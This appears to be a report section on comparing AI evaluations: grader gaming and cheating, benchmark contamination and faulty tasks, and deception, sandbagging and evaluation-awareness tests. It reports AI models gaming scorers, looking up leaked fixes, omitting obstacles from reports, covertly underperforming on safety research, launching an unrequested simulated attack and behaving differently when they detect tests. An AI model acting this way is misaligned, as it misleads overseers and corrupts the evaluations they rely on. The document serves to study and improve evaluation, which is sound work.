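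GPT-5.4 is a less extreme case. OpenAI reports that its initial success rate would have given a horizon of roughly 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of the successes came from cheating, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so without the review GPT-5.4 would have appeared slightly ahead, even though its corrected horizon was only half as long.

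### Different rates of cheating and different reviewers

Reviewers rarely catch everything. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in a share h of its runs and successfully cheats in a share c. If reviewers catch a share d of the cheating and count it as failure, the published score is

h + (1 − d) × c

Two models might both succeed honestly in 40% of their runs, while one also cheats successfully in 20% and the other in 5%. If reviewers catch half of each model's cheating and the rest counts as success, the models score 50% and 42.5%. The model that cheats more scores higher, even though the reviewers treated both alike.

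Reviewing one model's runs more carefully than another's can have the same effect. If both models cheat in 20% of their runs, but reviewers catch 90% of the first model's cheating runs and 30% of the second's, the scores are 42% and 54%. At METR, software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then check them. A tester that publishes the automatic scorer's results without review is in effect setting d to zero.

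AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* gives reason to expect cheating rates to differ. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat in some of AISI's hacking tests, and the methods varied widely. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, so testers can't correct for cheating by assuming it rises with capability. AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts, and the reported rates include failed attempts, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results.

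Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has looked for cheating that actually succeeded. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described how CAISI searched its stored transcripts with an AI tool. One category it found was grader gaming, in which a model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task. (The other, finding the solution somewhere, is a form of contamination.)

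On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, models succeeded by gaming the grader in at least 4.8% of runs. Models are supposed to exploit a particular software vulnerability, and the scorer checks whether the expected effect appears on the target. Some models caused the effect in a cruder way, without using the vulnerability, so their scores overstated the skill the test was meant to measure.

On SWE-bench Verified, the overall rate of grader gaming was 0.2%, but CAISI found all five cases in o4-mini's 498 tasks and none for the four other models. Cheating therefore raised o4-mini's score by about one percentage point and left the other models' scores unchanged. CAISI's staff confirmed the successful cases by hand, but the search may have missed others. CAISI had also collected the runs for other purposes, with different models and numbers of attempts on different tests, so the figures are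 poorly suited to ranking models by how much they cheat.

Testers may also disagree about what counts as cheating. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no stated rule. A tester who applies only the written rules would give the same solution full marks. CAISI points out that such loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions.

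### When judges disagree

Different judges can also score the same honest work differently. In the AgentRewardBench runs that Huang analysed, the benchmark's software check missed 42% of the successes that experts recognised, while the GPT-4o-mini judge counted 18% of the failures as successes. The success rate for the same runs was therefore roughly 19% according to the software, 28% according to the experts and 36% according to GPT-4o-mini.

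Automatic checks can give higher scores than an assessment of the work as a whole, because code can pass every test and still be unfit for use. METR says that agents' performance dropped substantially in a follow-up study when it assessed their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

*OSWorld 2.0* uses an AI judge only where software can't check the result, for example to decide whether an edited picture meets the requirements. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fills in yes-or-no checklists that account for 11.5% of the total score and never more than half of any task's score. XLANG Lab tested each set of judging instructions on both correct and plausible but wrong results before accepting it. This limits the effect of any preference the judge has for other Claude models, but can't rule one out.

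A judge's mistakes carry over into any success rate as they do into attack success rates. If a judge recognises the same share of real successes (TPR) for two systems and wrongly accepts the same share of failures (FPR), it will measure the gap between their true success rates, α_A and α_B, as

(TPR − FPR) × (α_A − α_B)

Huang's figures imply that the GPT-4o-mini judge recognised about 82% of real successes. With a false positive rate of 18%, a true lead of 10 points would appear as about 6.4 points. Error rates that are the same for both systems shrink a lead without changing the order, as long as the judge does better than chance. The order can change if the error rates differ, which is presumably why this judge ranked GPT-4o above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

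Testers can correct for these errors by having experts and the automatic judge mark the same sample of runs. Suppose experts count 40 runs in a sample of 100 as successes and 60 as failures. The judge accepts 32 of the successes and 12 of the failures, so TPR is 80% and FPR is 20%. The true rate can then be estimated from the judge's rate on the full set of runs:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

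If the judge reports 44% on the full set, the corrected rate is (0.44 − 0.20)/0.60, or 40%.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. Dividing by 0.60 enlarges any chance error in the measured rate by two thirds, and with only 40 successes in the sample, the TPR has a margin of error of about 12 points. The sample also needs runs from every system in the comparison, because a judge may misread one system's style more often than another's. When Huang fitted a correction on three agents and applied it to the fourth, the error fell for both automatic judges, whichever agent was left out. All four agents had done the same kinds of tasks, however, so the correction might not work as well on a different test.

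Two institutes with different judges can also mark a shared sample of runs. This would show how often their marks differ and in which direction. The institutes would still have to agree on a rule for what counts as success, such as whether the agent that leaked a key completed its task.

### Rescoring stored runs

Once two testers have agreed on a rule, they can apply it to runs they have already stored. They can calculate both the partial score and full completion from marks for each task, but not from a list of passes and failures, which doesn't record how far the failed runs got. Separate records of each attempt let testers compare the models on one attempt each, and full transcripts let the same reviewers check both models for cheating.

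For some tests, testers need to keep more than the transcript. *OSWorld 2.0* scores the final state of the computer, so rescoring a run may require the files and website records that the agent left behind. Reading every transcript by hand can also take too long. CAISI had so many that it used AI reviewers to search them (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*).

Rescoring a run can't show what the model would have done under a different rule. METR calculated three horizons for Sol by scoring the same runs in different ways, but none of them measures how Sol would have done without cheating, because those honest attempts never took place. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often models cheat. If one tester's instructions forbid a shortcut and another's don't mention it, applying the same penalty to both sets of transcripts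 wouldn't make the comparison fair.

The same problem can arise without any cheating. An agent told that it will get partial credit may complete the easy parts and move on, while one told that only finished work counts may spend longer checking for mistakes. Rescoring both by full completion would put the first agent at a disadvantage. An agent told that it has four attempts may also try a riskier approach on the first than it would if it had only one.

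When the scoring rule has probably affected how the models behaved, testers need new runs. Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes and stating the rules clearly in the prompt. To limit the number of reruns, testers could make these changes only to the tasks on which either model cheated, and rerun both models on all of those tasks. The new runs would replace the guess about q with a measurement. Reviewers would still have to read the transcripts, because a model may find another shortcut after one is closed.

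## Contamination and faulty tasks

A system that has already seen the answer to a task can pass it without being able to solve it, a problem known as contamination. A system can also do a task correctly and still fail because the scoring software checks for something the instructions left out. Contamination makes scores too high, while faulty tasks mostly make them too low. Either problem can make rankings wrong if it affects some systems more than others.

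### How answers reach a system

A system can get a test's answers in three ways, all of which OpenAI counts as contamination. Its developer may have trained it on the test's own tasks and solutions, often by accident, since many are on the public web. The developer may also have trained it on close variants, such as reworded questions. Or the system may find the answer during the test, online or in a file that the testers left within its reach.

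CAISI points out that a model can find answers during a test even when the test is newer than the model, because this doesn't depend on training. Cybench consists of challenges from past hacking competitions, in which the competitor has to find a secret string. CAISI caught GPT-5 downloading a published walkthrough, searching it for the string and submitting what it found. In another case, agents found a solution that somebody had left in a configuration file by mistake.

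Few of the runs CAISI searched in 2025 succeeded through leaked solutions. Hamin and Edelman report that at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified did so.

Tests built from public software projects are especially prone to contamination. In SWE-bench Verified, agents have to fix bugs that programmers fixed long ago, so the answer is in the project's later history. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench because the test environment still contained that history and the model read the fixes in it.

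### Why unequal exposure matters

Let c be the share of tasks whose answers have leaked to a system, and a its true success rate. If the system passes every leaked task, and these tasks are about as hard as the others, then

score = c + (1 − c) × a

Suppose system A can solve 40% of the tasks and has seen the answers to 30%, while system B can solve 50% and has seen the answers to 5%:

A: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58%

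B: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 52.5%

Suppose model A would score 40% and model B 50% if neither had seen any answers, but A has seen the answers to 30% of the tasks and gets all of those right. A then scores 58% and ranks first, although B is 10 points better. If both had seen those answers, B would lead by 65% to 58%, so equal exposure would shrink B's lead to 7 points but keep the order correct.

Newer models tend to have had more exposure to an old public test than older models, because their training data can contain more copies and discussion of it. Exposure can also differ between testers. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without. CAISI discovered this only by reading the others' transcripts.

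Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured how much such access matters. The post comes from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5. Jain ran models in Cursor's standard harness and then in a stricter one, which removed each project's history and blocked the web apart from the registries that supply software libraries. These are some of the results on SWE-bench Multilingual, at the highest effort setting listed for each model:

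| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

When the models could access the answers, Composer 2.5 ranked second of the four and Opus 4.6 ranked last. Without access, the two swapped places. The gaps between the lower three are small, so noise may have affected their order. Still, Composer 2.5 lost more than 7 points and Opus 4.6 almost none, so the standard scores are a poor basis for comparing them.

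The drops were larger on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. An AI reviewer that read the transcripts found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks. With c = 0.55 and a score of 87.1%, the formula gives a true success rate of 71%, close to the 73% in the strict harness. Opus 4.8 lost only 14 points, evidently because it could have solved most of the leaked tasks without the known fix.

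The match may be partly luck. Cursor's strict harness still let agents install software libraries, and CAISI had seen o3 install a newer version of a library and read the fix in its code. Some of the 73% could therefore still come from agents looking up the fix.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported evidence of contamination and faulty tasks. To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix down to the line numbers. Because GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have revealed them in its questions, OpenAI used a second AI judge to check the strongest cases for leaks.

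OpenAI also examined 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name the instructions never mention. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions didn't ask for.

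That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the test "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

Contamination can help a model pass a faulty task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the instructions didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled which version of the software had introduced that parameter. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the set, and the best published score had risen by about the same amount in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Contamination could have caused a good part of that rise, although these figures don't prove that it did.

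OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the test). Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the test is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task in which the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two.

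No one has published an independent check of either audit, and OpenAI's own models compete on both tests. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports a separate review of all of SWE-bench Pro, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Without the tasks whose main fault was being too easy to pass, OpenAI's two figures are 23% and 25%, which are roughly compatible with that range.

Tests that are too easy to pass may be a bigger problem than these audits suggest. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Maintainers can reject working code for reasons such as style, so this doesn't mean that half of the passing solutions were wrong.

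### How faulty tasks distort a gap

If a share u of the tasks is impossible as written, and a model solves a share a of the sound ones, its score is

(1 − u) × a

If 30% of the tasks can't be solved honestly (u = 0.30), models that solve 98% and 90% of the sound tasks score 69% and 63%. The gap shrinks from 8 points to under 6, and both models appear to have plenty of room to improve, although the stronger one has almost none. If a developer set a safety threshold at 80% on this test, no model could reach it honestly, however dangerous it was, because the highest honest score is 70%.

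The distortion is worse when some models know the hidden requirements. If a model has learned them for a share m of the faulty tasks, its score becomes

(1 − u) × a + u × m

Suppose 16% of the tasks are faulty. Model A solves 95% of the sound tasks and has memorised the hidden requirements for 40% of the faulty ones, while model B solves 98% and has memorised 5%. A scores 86% overall and B scores 83%. Once models can solve nearly all the sound tasks, most of the remaining difference in their scores comes from what they have memorised.

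OpenAI reports that the best SWE-bench Pro score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 23–25% of the benchmark's tasks were unsolvable, no model could honestly score above about 77%. Either models passed some of those tasks by luck or through leaked answers, or OpenAI counted too many tasks as broken.

Faulty tasks changed the ranking less on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the figure rose to 42%. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the corrected set but the ranking stayed similar.

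Faulty tasks affect FrontierMath and SWE-bench differently, probably because FrontierMath is almost entirely private. A model can't learn the mistakes in an answer key it has never seen, so the errors should lower most models' scores similarly. SWE-bench's hidden requirements are on the public web, where models can learn them.

Replacing a test can change a ranking much more than correcting one. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. With the replacement, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. But the new test also has different tasks, so contamination may not explain the whole change.

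### What each check can show

Probing a model for memorised details can prove that it has seen a task but can't rule this out, because having seen the task may make a model more likely to think of the fix even if it can't recite it. A probe also doesn't measure c, since reciting one fix tells us little about the other tasks. When OpenAI probed models on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model recited a complete fix. But Opus 4.8 looked up more than half the answers on SWE-bench Pro, so a benchmark that does well on one check still needs the others.

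Transcript review is better at catching lookups than memorised answers, because the transcript records the agent's commands. NIST found that AI reviewers were more reliable when they had the intended solution for comparison, and that combining several reviewers' verdicts reduced the effect of one reviewer's mistakes. But a model can write out a memorised answer without saying so, and reviewers may then see only an unusually quick and accurate solution.

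Rerunning a test without web access shows how much that access affected the score. Hamin and Edelman cite a study by the company Scale AI in which blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%. However, part of any such drop may come from losing legitimate help. CAISI saw agents consult software documentation and a public database of factorised numbers, which a real attacker could also use. It now runs coding tests fully offline, but lets agents install software and visit approved sites in hacking tests. Running a test offline doesn't remove anything the model learned in training.

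Two testers may also close different loopholes. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety hid the projects' histories and blocked five GitHub addresses in its own copy of the test. It warns that the official copy for the same testing software may still have these loopholes, and that stronger models may find ways around its fixes.

If tasks are written after both models have finished training, neither model can have trained on those exact tasks. The models may still have trained on close variants, and an agent with web access can still find the answers if the tasks come from public material. Once somebody publishes the tasks, later models may train on them.

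### What private tests cost

Private tasks protect against contamination through both training and search as long as they stay private. Running the test can expose them, because a tester who uses a developer's own service has to send the questions to that company. Epoch AI notes that testers may avoid such services for private benchmarks because the services often offer weaker data security.

Some developers may also have more access to a private test than others. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on these problems, but outsiders can't easily rule it out.

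The main drawback of keeping tasks private is that outsiders can't inspect them or rerun the test. Only 12 FrontierMath problems were public, so outsiders had little chance of discovering that 42% of the full set had errors, and Epoch had to find them itself. By contrast, the SWE-bench leaderboard hosts logs of the submitted runs. When users discovered that agents could read future fixes in the projects' histories, other people could use the logs to check how much this had affected the results.

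NIST's compromise is to publish the data for a representative subset and keep the rest private. A subset of this kind can also help testers to estimate exposure. If the public and private tasks are equally hard, and only the public ones have leaked, then

c = (public score − private score) / (1 − private score)

A model that scores 70% on the public tasks and 60% on the private ones would have c = 0.10/0.40, or 25%. Both sets have to be large for this to work, because chance alone could easily produce a 10-point gap on 12 public problems.

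### Which comparisons survive

The safest comparison is between models from about the same date, tested on fresh private tasks with the same access to the web and files. Neither model has had extra months to pick up the tasks or discussion of them. A lead on an old public test is much weaker evidence, particularly when one model is newer or the testers haven't said what the agents could look up.

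Testers can still use an old test if they correct it and rerun both models being compared. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath. Comparing that with an older model's score on the original problems would exaggerate progress, because the corrections raised every model's score. Testers could rescore stored answers where Epoch removed a problem or changed only its answer, but they need new runs where it changed the question.

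Testers can also bias a test if they use one model's results to choose which tasks to correct. OpenAI picked its 138 SWE-bench Verified problems because o3 had trouble with them. Deleting only the faulty ones would remove many of o3's failures, but would leave in any faulty problems that o3 had passed and other models had failed. The corrected test would then favour o3. Reviewers can avoid this by checking the whole set, or by choosing which tasks to check without looking at any one model's results.

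## Comparing deception evaluations

A deception evaluation puts a model in a situation where it could mislead somebody and measures how often it does. Testers use the word "deception" for several kinds of behaviour, and they build very different situations to provoke them. If one tester reports a rate of 5% for one model and another tester reports 20% for a different model, these figures alone are almost no evidence about which model is more honest.

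### What testers count as deception

| Kind | What the model does | What a tester has to show |
|---|---|---|
| False statement through ignorance | Says something untrue that it takes to be true | That the statement is false |
| Lying | Says something that it takes to be untrue | What the model believes, as well as what it said |
| Concealment | Leaves out something the user would want to know | That the model knew it and that it mattered |
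| Sandbagging | Deliberately performs below its ability | What the model can do when it tries |
| Scheming | Secretly pursues a goal its developers or users don't share | The goal, and the steps that hide it |

Suppose that in each of 100 test runs, an agent loses some customer records and then reports on its work. In 60 runs, it mentions the loss. In 25, it knows about the loss but leaves it out. In 10, it knows about the loss but claims that the records are intact. In the other 5, it makes the same claim because it never noticed the loss. The rate of false statements is 15%, the rate of lying is 10%, and the rate of knowingly misleading the user is 35%. A tester could publish any of these as the agent's deception rate.

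Real tests differ in the same way. MASK, a public benchmark from 2025, measures lying. The model first answers a neutral question, which shows what it believes, and then answers again in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. MASK counts conflicting answers as a lie. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times is only mistaken, but it would still lose points on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions that checks only whether answers are true.

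OpenAI's alignment evaluations include tests of whether models hide or misrepresent obstacles that kept them from finishing a task, as described in *How we measure alignment*. According to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, two recent models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles from their reports. An average over all the alignment evaluations could easily hide the increase in omissions.

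### Why a rate belongs to a scenario

An AI sales agent might learn that its product has a fault. Its instructions may set the goal of closing the sale or of helping the customer choose. It may have an incentive to hide the fault, such as knowing that the company will replace the agent if sales drop. Its opportunity to deceive depends on whether the customer can look the fault up. The pressure may be one mild reminder about targets or five angry messages from a manager. All of these can change how often the agent hides the fault, and the tester's definition of deception determines whether keeping quiet about it counts.

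A published deception rate is an average over the tester's scenarios, so it depends on the mix of scenarios, just as an average success rate depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose model A deceives in 1% of low-pressure runs and 30% of high-pressure runs, while model B deceives in 5% and 15%. If 90% of the runs are low-pressure, A's overall deception rate is 3.9% and B's is 6%. If 90% are high-pressure, A's rate is 27.1% and B's is 14%. Both results are correct, because A deceives less often than B under low pressure but more often under high pressure.

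Small changes to a scenario can have very large effects. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a roundup of research papers, mentions a study in which a single change to the harness raised the rate of scheming from 0% to 59%. The model tested could rank at either end of a league table, depending on which version of the harness the tester used.

Deception rates in ordinary work can be very low. Transformer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from the work of OpenAI's employees. (These actions included uploading sensitive data as well as making up research results, so this isn't purely a deception rate.) To have an 80% chance of detecting that another model does this half as often, a tester would need about 19,000 tasks per model. If a staged scenario raised the two rates to 30% and 15%, about 120 runs per model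 would be enough. However, the model that deceives more in the staged scenario may not be the one that deceives more in ordinary work.

Chouldechova and colleagues want testers who measure attacks to define, before they start, what counts as a success, which population of requests they are sampling from, and the conditions of the attack. The same list works for deception, with scenarios in place of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that a precise definition can have nothing to do with safety, such as one that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as bad behaviour.

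*How to design environments for understanding model motives* recommends instructions with only one clear interpretation, a realistic setting, and nothing that implicitly pushes the model towards the behaviour under study. If the sales agent could reasonably take its instructions as an order to hide faults, the test may measure obedience rather than deception.

There is no accepted standard for comparing deception evaluations, and OpenAI's 2026 guidance for outside testers does not set one. According to OpenAI, one difficulty is that harnesses that let models work for longer may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour testers need to look for.

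### Two results from the UK AI Security Institute

Holding the scenario fixed removes many of these problems. TNW reported in September 2026 that AISI had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off. The model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This evaluation measures behaviour other than lying, but it has the same difficulties.

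Those percentages would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If those were the real counts, Fisher's exact test would give p ≈ 0.006, which would be good evidence that Astra completes such attacks more often in that scenario.

It is weaker evidence that Astra is more inclined to attack, because completing an attack also takes skill:

rate of completed attacks = rate of attempts × success rate per attempt

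If both models had attempted the attack in 32% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 91% of its attempts and Sol in 20%, they would have completed it in about 29% and 6% of runs, respectively. The models would be equally likely to attempt the attack but not equally able to complete it. To distinguish tendency from ability, testers would need to count failed attempts too.

Another AISI result gives 17 unsanctioned actions for one model and 2 for another, in 122 runs. These counts can't be compared without the number of runs for each model. If each model had 122 runs, the rates were about 14 actions per 100 runs for the first and fewer than 2 for the second. If 122 was the total, with 110 runs for the first model and 12 for the second, the rates would be about 15 and 17 per 100, and the order would reverse. One run can also contain several unsanctioned actions, so the 17 actions could come from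 only three or four runs.

### "Safety Under Scaffolding"

The format of the questions can change a safety score more than the harness does. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models in four set-ups, with a total of 62,808 runs. The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. None measures lying or scheming directly, though the test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) comes close.

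| Set-up | What happens to the question | Change in safe answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Goes straight to the model | baseline |
| ReAct | The model works through written reasoning steps | −0.7 |
| Multi-agent | Other agents criticise the answer | −0.6 |
| Map-reduce | Separate calls of the model work on pieces of it | −7.3 |

Only map-reduce had much effect. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, which means one extra unsafe answer for about every 14 questions. The multi-agent set-up had an effect small enough to pass a formal equivalence test with a 2-point margin that Gringras had fixed in advance.

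Much of the map-reduce effect was an artefact of losing the multiple-choice options. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's summary, reports that at most 4% of the separate calls still contained the options. Passing them along removed 40% to 89% of the drop, or roughly 3 to 6.5 of the 7.3 points.

Gringras then compared multiple-choice and open questions. On the same sycophancy questions, 33.7% of answers were safe with multiple choice and 53.3% without it. TruthfulQA scores rose from 79.3% to 85.0% when the options were removed. Two control tests suggest that these increases were not due to more lenient marking of open answers. Without the options, scores for general knowledge fell by 9.2 points and scores for facts about AI hardly changed. Two testers could therefore get results almost 20 points apart for the same models on the same sycophancy questions if only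 one of them used multiple choice.

The wording of the harness's instructions also affected scores. Asking models to analyse their answers for bias and reconsider them worsened bias scores by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral's model, so the same safety instruction can change the gap between two models by nearly 20 points. Similar instructions about misconceptions improved truthfulness. Gringras suggests that reconsidering leads models to overturn good answers on tasks they already do well and to catch mistakes on tasks they do badly.

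The order of the models also reversed from one test to another. Gringras calculated how reliably an average over the tests would rank them, much as Hardy and colleagues did for harnesses. The result is close to 1 if the tests rank the models in nearly the same way, and zero if a model's rank on one test doesn't help predict its rank on another.

The estimate was 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.752. Four tests are too few to show whether an overall safety ranking would be useless or fairly reliable. The reversals aren't very surprising, because the tests reward different behavior. A model that refuses many questions may avoid biased answers, but it will do badly on a test of needless refusals. Anyone who averages the two scores has to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one biased answer.

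Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the six models tested and had the highest safety scores. The main conclusions held when he excluded Opus 4.6 from the analysis, but a replication using software built with another model would be more convincing.

### Underperformance with and without a motive

A sandbagging test compares how a model does with and without a reason to fail:

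sandbagging = accuracy without the reason − accuracy with it

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, indicated to GPT-5.5 that a high score might lead its developers to remove the tested ability or block the model's release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly, scoring 100% on two versions of a question-answering test and 99.6% on another task.

Apollo also read the model's written reasoning. It found at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples that gave the model a reason to fail, and in none of the counterfactual samples. The reason to fail presumably caused the suspicion, since few real users mention that a good answer may lead to retraining. This problem is hard to avoid because sandbagging tests need to give the model such a reason.

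The result is reassuring about the behaviour Apollo saw, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would have tried as hard if it had believed the threat. It would therefore be hard to compare GPT-5.5 with a model that got a worse score, 97%, but never suspected a test.

OpenAI found another kind of underperformance in GPT-6 Astra, according to a company report quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers noticed that on safety work, Astra added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then built a coding evaluation with matched tasks. Astra met about 16% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was described as capabilities research and about 10% when it was described as safety research.

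Whether that is sandbagging depends on the definition. OpenAI's guidance defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence of strategy here. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treated the tasks as suspicious and underperformed instead of refusing openly. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by 50%, from 6 points to about 9, which fits his explanation reasonably well. A tester would report a large effect for Astra if any hidden underperformance counts as sandbagging, but none so far if it has to be strategic.

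Motives are also hard to infer because different ones can produce the same drop in accuracy. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises two that Anthropic considers possible. A model might underperform because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or because it wants to improve its chances of being deployed or to face less monitoring. Only the second would be a sign of scheming.

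### How models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is being tested. It is a much bigger problem for behaviour evaluations than for most capability evaluations. A model that knows it is being tested still has to solve the problems in a mathematics test, but it can pass an honesty test by being honest only during the test.

In November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor studied which features let models recognise alignment tests. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, they had AI agents investigate 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a honeypot, a trap that tempts the model to misbehave. This is more worrying than a general suspicion of being tested, because a model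 that can identify alignment tests could behave well only in those tests.

If newer models more often recognise that they are being tested, they are harder to compare with older ones, even on the same test. OpenAI says that environments which seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, but the two scored similarly on most alignment evaluations. The same score may therefore be weaker evidence of good behaviour for the newer model.

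Comparing a model's deception rate before and after alignment training can be misleading, because a lower rate may mean that the model has become more honest or that it has become better at noticing when it is being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo says that some of the alignment training Apollo studied with OpenAI at least doubled evaluation awareness.

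Capabilities training can also be a cause. OpenAI found that models since o3 reasoned more about how a task was graded or supervised as this training went on. The company calls this reasoning "metagaming", and it also occurred in games and capability tests.

### What a model thinks the test is for

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety evaluation and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluation, contrary to the usual assumption that a model behaves better when it detects a test.

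Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. It also reports that the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use.

The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the genuine warning for a trick.

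Models that make such guesses may also differ in other ways, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance. Telling it the evaluation's correct purpose raised its performance substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered it.

Two models that would respond to a real warning in the same way can therefore score differently because one guesses the purpose of the test correctly more often. Suppose both succeed in 61.3% of runs when they guess correctly and 22.8% when they guess wrongly. If model A guesses correctly in 80% of runs and model B in 40%, A scores 53.6% and B scores 38.2%, a 15-point gap that comes entirely from how often each guesses correctly.

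Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more extreme effect in an Anthropic experiment. Researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, which rewarded cheating. The model still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but it would help if the prompt said that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. An obvious test would overestimate how often this model misbehaves elsewhere.

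### Why awareness is hard to measure

Testers mostly count the runs in which a model writes that it may be in a test, which misses any recognition it doesn't write down. METR once planted fake labels in some of GPT-5's tasks. According to METR's report, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the model refused more often when a label said that the task tested dangerous hacking skills or that refusal was the desired behaviour, but it rarely mentioned the label's influence in its final output. Anthropic says its models may be aware of evaluations more consistently than researchers currently believe.

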